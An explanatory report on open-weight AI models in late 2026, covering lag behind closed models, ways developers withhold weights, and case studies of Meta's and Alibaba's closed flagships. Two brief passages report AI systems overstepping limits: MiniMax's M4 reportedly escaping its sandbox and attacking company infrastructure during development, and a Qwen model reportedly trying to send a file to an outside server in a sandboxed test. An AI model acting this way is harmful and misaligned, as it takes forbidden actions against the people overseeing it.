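# What happens if the leading open-weight AI developers stop releasing their best models

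## Open weights, who publishes the strongest ones, and the ways a developer can close up

A trained large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Other companies, most of them Chinese, publish their models' weights on public sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can copy them. Models published this way are called open-weight models. A handful of developers supply the strongest ones, and any of them could stop releasing them.

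Open-weight models are less open than open-source software. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in its running comparison *开放权重模型比较*, counts a model as open if anyone can download the weights, host them and customise them, for instance by fine-tuning (a further, shorter round of training). ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that the training data, the pipelines that prepare the data and the training code usually stay private. An outsider can therefore run and alter such a model, but cannot repeat the work that produced it. If the developer stops releasing models, the public keeps the last one but lacks the means to make the next.

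### Why nobody can take a release back

A customer who uses a model through a website or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) does not have a copy of it. The developer receives every request, sets the price, and can bar the customer or retire the model. Once someone downloads a model, the developer loses this control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that anyone with the computing power can then use the model however they like, including for cyberattacks. Ordinary firms also value this independence. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* mentions freedom from any one provider and control over one's own data. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* gives the example of the financial company Revolut, which had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on Revolut's own servers.

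A developer that stops releasing weights can withhold only future models, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports 94,403 downloads of that model as of 2 September 2026, and 441,348 of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. If Z.ai deleted both files, those copies would still work on machines it has no access to. China's Ministry of Commerce seems to accept this. ChinaTalk reports that the ministry's October draft of export controls on large models does not cover technology that is already public.

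Running a model also takes far more than downloading it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, take up about 5.6 terabytes in 16-bit precision and about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits per number. According to Webster, the hardware to run the most capable open models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. Users without that hardware can rent access to an open model from a hosting company. Artificial Analysis lists 18 services offering K3.1 Pro and 29 offering GLM-5.3. If Moonshot shut its own API, the other services could keep offering K3.1 Pro within the terms of the licence.

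### The lag behind closed models

The frontier is the capability of the best existing model, open or closed. The open frontier is the capability of the best model with published weights. Lag is the number of months since the frontier was at the open frontier's current level. In *Prediction*, a post on the blog of the AI company Doubleword, Dborin measures lag by taking the best open score on a benchmark and finding when closed models reached it.

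Published weights do not disappear, so the open frontier can stop rising but cannot fall. If every leading developer stopped publishing today, the lag would grow by one month every month until someone released a better open model.

Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models at 54 on its index at the end of April, 6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 60. How many months such a gap amounts to depends heavily on the test. In Moonshot's own results, which IT之家 reproduces, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just short of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, which suggests hardly any lag. But on HLE-Diamond, a test of reasoning and knowledge, it scored 39.4 against Astra's 65.8. On Agent Arena, a ranking that Moonshot did not run and that draws on more than 17,500 real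 working sessions, K3.1 Pro came first among open models but thirteenth overall.

Dborin's title predicted that a frontier open model would arrive on 3 December 2026. The Shanghai company MiniMax unveiled its flagship M4 that day, but launched it without weights. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) also reports that MiniMax admitted M4 lags well behind the best models outside China.

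### Total parameters, active parameters and training compute

Most large open models are mixture-of-experts models. They consist of many specialised sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token, the word fragment in which a model reads and writes. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them, about 2.4%, for each token. The amount of calculation per token depends on this smaller number, but all the parameters have to be stored.

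Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training, follows from the active count by a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from roughly two operations per active parameter when the model processes a token (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust that parameter. Take GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model. The Decoder's *Chinese AI lab Zhipu releases GLM-5 under MIT license* gives 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and 28.5 trillion training tokens:

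6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

ChinaTalk, citing the research institute Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GLM-5 took about a third of that. Using total parameters in the formula by mistake would give 1.3 × 10²⁶, nearly nineteen times the correct figure. That error would matter legally because it would put GLM-5 above the 10²⁶ threshold in both China's draft controls and California's SB 53.

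The rule covers the tokens a model trains on, but people usually apply it only to the initial training on text, which leaves out a growing part of how models are now trained. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by adding large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to its predecessor, Kimi K3. The text-only estimate would be the same for both models, although K3.1 Pro is clearly better.

### The leading releasers in late 2026

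Scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are comparable only within one version of the index. In August, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, recorded a score of 52 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B; the model scores 20 on version 5.0.1. The table gives version 5.0.1 scores as of 17 November 2026 and the release status of each model's weights as of 4 December.

| Developer | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights and known licence terms | Score |
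|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T | 104B | Out since 4 November, own licence | 46 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B | Out since July, own licence | not listed |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 552B | 16B | Out | 33 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 1.7T | – | Out since April | not listed |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 753B | 40B | Out, own licence close to MIT | 32 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small | 594B | 17B | Out | 31 |
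| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1T | 42B | Out | 30 |
| Mistral | Large 4 | 1.1T | 52B | Counted as open by Artificial Analysis | 26 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 27B | 27B | 27B | Out | 20 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | over 2T | – | Unconfirmed | not listed |
| Tencent | Hy4 | 770B | 49B | Out since 20 November, Apache 2.0 | not listed |
| MiniMax | M4 | 2.74T | 66B | Not out, no licence yet | not listed |

K3.1 Pro is open. Moonshot offered it through its API on 23 October and, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November. M4 is not open yet, despite headlines suggesting otherwise. According to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), the model's repository contained only a technical report and a notice that the weights were coming. In that report, MiniMax ranks M4 first among open-weight models on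 27 of 30 benchmarks, although nobody can download the weights yet.

The evidence that Mistral's Large 4 has open weights is Artificial Analysis' classification, which lists Mistral as the only host. It is less clear whether Qwen3.8-Max is open. ChinaTalk names it among the Chinese models above two trillion parameters, next to a separate entry called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Alibaba names its downloadable models this way, with the total parameter count first and the active count after the "A", so the second entry may well be an open edition of the flagship, but the name is weak evidence of a release. Artificial Analysis' comparison doesn't include Meta's open model, Muse Glimmer.

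Several of the best models have moved away from standard licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow nearly any use, including commercial use. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro requires companies that sell the model as a service and bill more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and requires very large products to display the model's name. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 follows the MIT licence almost word for word, as noze found, but Xataka reports that it adds a safety review for providers with revenue above $10 billion. None of these conditions prevents a download, so both models still count as open.

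K3.1 Pro leads the table by 13 points, while the next four models are within 3 points of one another. On this index, at least, Moonshot alone set the open frontier in November 2026. If it had held K3.1 Pro back, the best open model would have scored 33. The top open score would have stayed the same if DeepSeek or Z.ai had stopped releasing weights that month. The top scores were closer in April, when Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek were within two points of each other on an older version of the index, and they could be close again if MiniMax publishes the weights of M4.

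### Five ways to close up

Closure means that a developer stops publishing the weights of its strongest models, whether or not it still publishes those of smaller ones. The simplest way to close is to stop publishing weights altogether. None of the Chinese companies in the table had done this, since each released some weights in the second half of 2026.

A developer can also close its flagship and keep publishing smaller models. Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max as a closed service, but Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips* reports that it opened Qwen4-35B-A3B, which by its name has 35 billion parameters and 3 billion active, on 4 December. The open frontier loses a contributor this way, but the loss is easy to underrate because releases continue and most downloaders may hardly notice. The developer also keeps much of its audience, since a smaller model can draw more downloads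 than the flagship. GLM-5.3-Flash drew almost five times as many as the full GLM-5.3.

Delaying the weights is now the most common way to close up. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro twelve days after the API. Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November, promised the weights "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026), and released them sixteen days after the launch. MiniMax hopes to keep the wait for M4 to a few weeks, with the weights following internal and outside safety reviews. Waits this short add little to the lag, but the wait for GLM-5.4 could be longer. Z.ai sells the model by subscription and says the weights will follow once it has finished hardening the model's safety. Xataka found no date for the release, and Z.ai has already announced that a significantly larger successor will be ready soon. Until the weights appear, outsiders can't distinguish an undated delay from a decision to keep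 the flagship closed. If a developer regularly releases weights only after its next flagship is on sale, its best model is never open, even though it keeps every promise to publish.

Developers may also publish the flagship with some of its abilities removed, so far mostly those related to hacking. MiniMax says that during development M4 chained several software vulnerabilities together, escaped its sandbox (a sealed test environment) and attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax then reduced some cyber abilities in the public version and reserved a separate Cyber edition for security research institutions that meet its requirements. According to IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*, Tencent left offensive material such as exploitation and penetration techniques out of Hy4's training data but kept defensive material such as bug fixing.

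Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. The published model solves 81% of the problems on the company's internal test xdev-bench-hard, modestly below the 90.5% that an unrestricted version solves. But one developer's restraint does not keep an ability from the public while another developer publishes it, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a much smaller open model, scores 85.7% on the same test in Moonshot's own table. Anyone can also fine-tune downloaded weights, so a removal lasts only until somebody with the data and the hardware trains the ability back in.

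Finally, regional withholding leaves the model open in most of the world but denies it, or the licence to use it, to people and firms in a particular jurisdiction. It differs from the other forms because weights on a public site can be copied across any border. The open frontier therefore stays where it was, and a determined individual in the excluded region can probably still get a copy. But a bank or hospital there cannot build on a model it has no right to use. For such users, the lag depends on the best model they may lawfully run, which can be much older than the best one they could download.

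## Meta: from open Llama models to closed flagships

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has already stopped publishing the weights of its best models. It began publishing its Llama models in 2023, and by March 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was claiming 1 billion downloads for them, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. By October 2026, Meta was selling access to two flagship models without releasing their weights, while offering weaker models for download.

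### Zuckerberg's argument for giving models away

Zuckerberg made his case for openness in July 2024 in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter released with Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model. Part of his argument was that open weights give customers independence, but he also explained why Meta would give away a model it had spent so much to build. Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, he wrote, so it would not lose revenue by making Llama free. Apple's control over what Meta could build for iPhones had convinced him not to rely on a competitor's platform, and a widely used Llama would attract tools and improvements that Meta could use too. He also expected competition to stay so close that releasing any single model would give away little. He thought open models would be safer because more people could examine them.

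Llama was already losing ground when Meta changed its policy. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Today Headline's *Meta releases Llama 4, a new crop of flagship AI models* describes DeepSeek's models as equal to or better than Meta's previous flagships, and cites reports that Meta set up war rooms to find out how DeepSeek had made them so cheap to run. In April Meta released Llama 4 in two downloadable sizes, Scout and Maverick, neither of which was a reasoning model. It also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters.

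Llama 4 was poorly received. Critics alleged that benchmark answers had leaked into its training data, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A Meta executive denied this at the time, saying "we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026). But some of the scores Meta advertised came from specialised versions of the model that it had not released, as Fortune noted a year later.

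### From Behemoth to Muse Wonder

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. Within weeks Wang and a few colleagues were discussing whether to abandon Behemoth and develop a closed model, according to two unnamed people who spoke to the New York Times (summarised in OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes*). Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests, according to a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana as *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company's position on open source was "unchanged" and that it had never released everything it developed.

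On 30 July Zuckerberg published another letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He still wanted to share the benefits of AI as widely as possible, but wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. She turned out to be right, although Zuckerberg had not committed to either course in that sentence. Meta may not have made up its mind yet. In August its new laboratory was still working on another Llama, which some employees called Llama 4.5, according to Hindustan Times' *Meet TBD Lab, Meta’s Superintelligence SWAT Team*.

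Meta instead released Muse Spark, which at its launch in April 2026 was available only in Meta's own products and, for selected partners, through a private API preview. Fortune pointed out that this made it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. But Meta never presented the change as permanent, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported on launch day that the company planned an open-source version.

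| Launch | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Open |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open |
| Previewed April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | Held back |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch, open edition on 15 October |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |

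Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters and a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Meta distilled it from a larger Muse model by training it on that model's outputs. In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg argued for American open-source AI. He complained that American laboratories face restrictions on training data that foreign ones avoid, but Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* also quotes him rejecting limits on access to foreign open models.

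The same day, 10 August, Meta promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within the next few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It didn't release them until 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open. The model is a serious release, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and Wang called it the most capable American open-weight model to date. But by then Meta had a better line to sell, having unveiled Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full earlier that week.

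### Why Meta closed its flagships

Safety is the reason Meta's executives have explained most fully. Wang told Bloomberg in June 2026 that Muse Spark "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, especially biological ones (Telecom Live, *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*). He argued that Meta has many ways to reduce such risks when it runs a model inside a product, but that this is much harder once the model is open (Observer, *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’*, 2026). Meta's own risk assessment fits this account, since the company judged the remaining risks acceptable for use within Meta AI, its assistant (*Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*).

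The order of events makes safety less convincing as the original cause. The talks about a closed model took place in July 2025, when the laboratory was only weeks old, and later reports of a new Llama suggest it had not yet decided what to build. The reported worry about Behemoth was that it was weak, not dangerous. In October 2026, Meta published a model from the Spark line after extra safety training. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports Meta's statement that this version passed the release criteria in its own safety framework. The biological warnings may well explain why outsiders had to wait six months for Spark's weights, but not why Meta was considering a closed model in the first place.

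Reporters have put more weight on money. The Decoder argued in April 2026 that Meta would have to start earning back its enormous spending on infrastructure and staff. Meta expected capital expenditure of $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion the year before. Reporters inferred this financial motive, and Meta did not give it as its reason. The evidence for it was thin at first because hardly anyone outside Meta could buy access to Muse Spark.

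Meta now has a much stronger commercial reason to keep its best models closed. Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* gives Muse Wonder's price as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Muse Wonder Full comes with subscriptions to Meta's coding tool at $50 or $200 a month. Zuckerberg's first commercial premise in 2024, that Meta did not sell access to models, is no longer true. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* explains that firms with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement before they can sell access to Muse Spark Open. Meta would have less reason to require this if it had no API of its own to protect.

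Meta may also have wanted to stop competitors from profiting from Llama. DeepSeek, for example, published smaller versions of R1 that it had built on Llama models. But this motive fits poorly with Meta's new licence, which lets developers distil Muse Spark Open into models of their own. Wang even expects developers in China to use it and regards foreign adoption as a good thing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta might still worry about rivals copying its best model. Wang's explanation for keeping the most advanced technology closed, "security and performance" in TechCentral.ie's paraphrase of a Bloomberg report, is too vague to show whether it does.

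The remaining explanation is the new leadership. The timing fits, since the reported talks began almost as soon as Wang's group existed. But Zuckerberg had hired that group because Llama 4 had failed, and he had the final say on any change of policy. He also still seems to believe in openness. According to TechCentral.ie, he suggested on a recent podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, a view that is hard to reconcile with keeping Muse Wonder closed.

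Most plausibly, Llama 4's failure started the change by bringing in new people with no stake in the old approach, and safety then affected when particular models could be released. Revenue probably keeps the flagships closed now. If so, a developer can stop releasing its best models openly without any law or accident forcing it to, while still praising open models.

### Who took over from Llama

Chinese developers had overtaken Llama before Meta closed any of its models. Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* recounts that R1 came out in January 2025, followed by stronger models from Alibaba and, from July, a series of releases from Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. That summer the computer scientist Andrew Ng observed that the best closed models were still American while the best open ones came mostly from China. Today Headline's *Meta changes course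 on open-source AI as China pushes ahead* reports his remark alongside Zuckerberg's "careful" letter, which came more than eight months before Muse Spark.

Downloads shifted toward Chinese models at about the same time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, puts the Chinese share at 17.1% in the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, also dates the start of China's lead to the summer of 2025. Download counts are a rough guide to use, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly. Still, both sources place the shift well before April 2026, when Meta first launched a flagship without releasing its weights.

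Switching seems to have been fairly easy for at least some users. Oversea-Chinese Banking in Singapore had built around 30 internal tools on a mix of Qwen, DeepSeek and Google's Gemma models, and told reporters that it could switch when it preferred a new model. *Life After Llama* notes that developers with projects built on Llama had more reason to worry about Muse Spark. For several months, the new family included no upgrade they could run themselves.

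Muse Spark was not far enough ahead of the open models of the time for its closure to make the lag grow. It scored 52 on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, according to VentureBeat, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, 53 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 57 for the leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. By the end of April, the best open models had reached 54 on Artificial Analysis' index. If those scores come from the same version, as the dates suggest, releasing Muse Spark openly on 8 April would have put Meta at or near the top of the open models for three weeks at most. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had passed 54 in February, so the lag on this index was roughly two months.

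Longer comparisons don't show the lag growing either. Epoch AI estimated it at about a year in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), when Llama 3.1 405B was one of the strongest open models. In October 2025 it put the average lag at around three months, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The methods differ, so the drop from a year to three months is imprecise, but the two estimates offer little evidence that Llama's decline held open models back.

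Users of open models lost very little from Meta's decision to close its best models while those models were mediocre, but by October 2026 they were probably losing a good deal. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, 2 points below Claude Opus 5.5 and 3 above GPT-6 Astra. If Meta had published those weights, open models' lag behind closed ones on that index would have almost disappeared. The model Meta did publish that week, Muse Spark Open, was not clearly the best open model. In Meta's own results it scored 76.4 on a programming test on which Kimi K3 scored 85, though it did better than Kimi K3 on a test of choosing and using tools, as the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) reports in *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي*.

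### Why another closure could go differently

Nobody had to step in for Meta, because several strong releasers were already publishing and had been ahead of it for months. Its case therefore doesn't show that other developers will replace whoever leaves the open frontier. In November 2026, by contrast, Moonshot was well ahead of every other releaser on the Artificial Analysis index. If it had held back Kimi K3.1 Pro, it is far from obvious who would have filled the gap, or when.

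Meta's troubles were also specific to Meta. The disappointing Llama 4 release gave Alibaba and DeepSeek no reason to stop releasing their models, and if anything made it easier for them to win users. Chinese officials were encouraging open development at the time, partly to protect against losing access to American technology. Nothing in 2025 resembled a ban on open releases by every Chinese developer, which would remove the leading releasers and most of their likely successors at once.

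Chinese competition may have helped to bring Meta back to open weights. Zuckerberg presented the return as a way for the United States and its allies to lead an ecosystem in which foreign laboratories had the advantage. If those laboratories stopped releasing their best models, Meta could take the lead with a much weaker model than it would need today, and would have less reason to release anything close to its best.

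## Alibaba: a closed Qwen4-Max beside open smaller models

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models, now has much the same arrangement as Meta, with a closed flagship and smaller open models, but it reached that arrangement differently. Its top models, named Max, were closed from the start in January 2025. Alibaba published one of them in August 2026 but kept the next one, Qwen4-Max, closed when it launched on 16 November. Less than three weeks later, it released a small open Qwen4 model.

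### A return to usual practice

Press accounts disagree about whether Alibaba broke with past practice in November by keeping Qwen4-Max's weights closed. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights*, contrasts the model with earlier Qwen flagships. TecAdmin, a site for system administrators, treats the release as a continuation of that practice, because Alibaba had also offered earlier Max models such as Qwen3-Max only through an API.

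Alibaba published the weights of its August flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba (2026) announced the model on 3 August and promised the weights for the following week. On the download page, Qwen, the team that builds the models, writes that the release makes a Max-class model open "for the first time". The team also writes there that Qwen3.8-Max is based on the downloadable Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which confirms the link suggested by the file's name.

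| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | First Max model | Closed |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Open |
| 17 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open |
| 20 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed |
| Mid-2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open, with features missing |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Open |
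| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| 4 December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Open |

Qwen3.8-Max was the exception, and Alibaba returned to its usual practice with Qwen4-Max. Stan's contrast still has some basis. In April 2025 the Qwen team called the open Qwen3-235B-A22B its flagship, in a post reproduced in The Decoder's *Qwen3 series from Alibaba debuts with benchmark results matching top competitors*. Alibaba first clearly separated closed large models from open small ones that September, when it launched Qwen3-Max, with more than a trillion parameters, only as a service. By April 2026 the split was stated policy. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Alibaba intended to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable ones for paying customers.

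Alibaba was already holding back some features in August. The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max accepts only text, while the version on Alibaba's cloud also takes images and video and has built-in tools. Users of the open version cannot switch off its step-by-step reasoning, and its default context (the amount of text it can handle at once) is 262,144 tokens instead of a million, although Qwen says users can extend it. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, firms that sell the open model as a service or build coding assistants on it also need a separate licence once their revenue passes $50 million a year.

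### Revenue from the cloud

Alibaba has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed. It rents out computing power, and if other companies can host the same model, they can compete with it for customers. Jordamøn reports that Alibaba aims for $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, which would take growth of more than 40% a year, and has pledged to spend $53 billion on AI infrastructure over three years. Qwen4-Max fits this plan because every way of using it runs through an Alibaba service. Mynavi News' *Alibaba、次世代AI「Qwen4-Max」をプレビュー公開* (2026) reports that the November preview was open only to subscribers of Alibaba's Token Plan.

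The same motive explains why Alibaba keeps opening small models. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing when they launch a product. On this view, the free models bring in customers who then pay for the flagship. By Jordamøn's count, people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times and built 113,000 variants by January 2026. A 2.4-trillion-parameter model probably adds little to that audience, since hardly anyone can run it at home. Hugging Face showed 978 downloads of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B in a month, though that undated count leaves out ModelScope, the Chinese site where Alibaba also published the weights.

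Alibaba's video models are perhaps the best evidence for the commercial explanation. Alibaba released versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its WAN video generator with open weights, and people downloaded them more than 30 million times. It then sold version 2.5 and its successors only as a service. Video generators have no obvious use in hacking, and Alibaba made this change well before China drafted its export controls.

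Qwen4-Max's lower price is weak evidence against this explanation. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, 25% less than it charged for Qwen3.8-Max. But the new model uses 25% fewer parameters for each token (71 billion instead of 95 billion), so each token should cost Alibaba less to produce.

Alibaba's decision to open Qwen3.8-Max is harder to explain, but competition is the most likely reason. While Alibaba kept its best models closed, Moonshot and Z.ai took turns leading the open field, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max within days of Moonshot making Kimi K3 available. But that pressure remained in November. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, and this time Alibaba did not respond by releasing weights. Revenue explains well why Alibaba has tended to keep its best models closed, but not what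 changed in the three months between Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max.

### The two-trillion-parameter line

In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls that include a threshold of 2 trillion parameters. Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max both exceed it, with 2.4 trillion each. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max before the proposal and withheld those of Qwen4-Max afterwards, as one would expect if the proposal were the reason.

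Other companies' behaviour makes this less convincing. Moonshot published the even larger Kimi K3.1 Pro after the draft came out, and MiniMax still promises to release the weights of M4, which is also above the threshold. Alibaba may be more cautious because it has far more business in China to lose, but nothing it has published supports that guess. The draft also does not cover technology that is already public, so a company worried about the threshold had some reason to publish quickly.

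Alibaba also offers Qwen4-Max outside China. TecAdmin lists prices for Singapore, Virginia, Frankfurt and Tokyo. Ding and Anderson report for Bloomberg that the draft rules could also restrict overseas deployment of "world-leading" models. If Alibaba runs Qwen4-Max on servers in those places, withholding the weights would not by itself exempt the model from the rules.

The draft's threshold would also let Alibaba open much larger models than the 35-billion-parameter Qwen4 model it had opened by 4 December. A Qwen4 model the size of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B would have only a fifth of the permitted parameters. Alibaba may be preparing larger open models, but so far the gap between its open and closed models is far wider than the draft would require.

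### Cyber risk

Alibaba says it tried to make Qwen4-Max less useful to attackers. According to Stan, the company removed training data meant to build attack skills and kept data for defensive work such as finding and fixing software flaws. It also added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Qwen models had already attracted some unwelcome attention in October, when the Canadian AI company Cohere said that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

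These precautions alone don't explain why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, since Tencent and Moonshot took similar ones and then released their weights. Ding and Anderson report the closure alongside the precautions, and a reader could easily take it as one of them, because keeping the weights private would stop outsiders from training the missing skills back in.

Keeping Qwen4-Max closed may also deny attackers little. In Alibaba's own results, it scores 48.5 on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 67.2 for the open Kimi K3.1 Pro. Terminal-Bench does not measure hacking, and Qwen4-Max could be better at hacking than its score implies. Still, these results give little sign that Alibaba was holding back a uniquely dangerous model.

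### What Alibaba has confirmed

Alibaba has confirmed that Qwen4-Max is closed, that it would open smaller Qwen4 models and that it filtered the training data. The launch reports by Stan, TecAdmin, and Ding and Anderson do not quote the company giving any of the three explanations for withholding the weights. The closest it came to a stated reason was its April policy of reserving the best models for paying customers, which supports the commercial explanation. But Alibaba stated that policy before it opened Qwen3.8-Max, so the policy does not amount to a reason for the November decision.

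Revenue is the most likely main reason for keeping Qwen4-Max closed, because it also explains closed models that predate the draft and those with no bearing on cyberattacks. The draft and worries about hacking may have helped persuade Alibaba not to repeat the August exception. Even if they did, withdrawing the draft would not necessarily lead Alibaba to release the next Max model's weights.

### What users lose when only the flagship closes

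Qwen3.8-Max is still the best open Qwen model. The table compares it with Qwen4-Max on five tests and includes Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open alternative. All the scores are Alibaba's own. TecAdmin reports the scores for the first four tests from Alibaba's launch charts. Hardwareluxx's *Qwen4-Max* gives the scores for the fifth, Work360, which Alibaba built to cover 721 professional fields.

| Test | Qwen4-Max (closed) | Qwen3.8-Max (open edition available) | Difference | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) |
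|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.7 | 69.3 | 6.4 | 75.5 |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 46.7 | 27.9 | 18.8 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 48.5 | 38.9 | 9.6 | 67.2 |
| ProgramBench | 31.5 | 28.0 | 3.5 | 25.0 |
| Work360 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 5.0 | – |

The gap is modest on three of the tests and large on Agents' Last Exam, which tests longer tasks that a model does on its own. The smaller gaps need careful reading. Qwen reported a score of 56.6 for Qwen3.8-Max on DeepSWE 1.1 in August, but Alibaba's November chart lists 69.3. That 12.7-point rise is twice Qwen4-Max's lead on the same test in that chart. Alibaba may have changed the test setup or improved the model on its cloud. If the cloud model improved and the published weights did not, people running the open version are further behind than the table shows.

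Comparisons between companies are no safer. Alibaba's chart has Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.6 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Moonshot's has it at 66.4.

Users of the open model also miss out on efficiency. Alibaba reports that Qwen4-Max needs 35% fewer tokens than Qwen3.8-Max on Work360. Combining that with the smaller number of active parameters gives a rough estimate of the calculation needed for each task:

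0.65 × (71 ÷ 95) ≈ 0.49

A company hosting Qwen4-Max itself might therefore do the same work with about half the computation, although this ignores other changes in the architecture.

Most users would never have run Qwen4-Max on their own machines, so they mainly lose the choice between hosting companies. They also cannot adapt the model, because Alibaba does not offer fine-tuning for it in any region.

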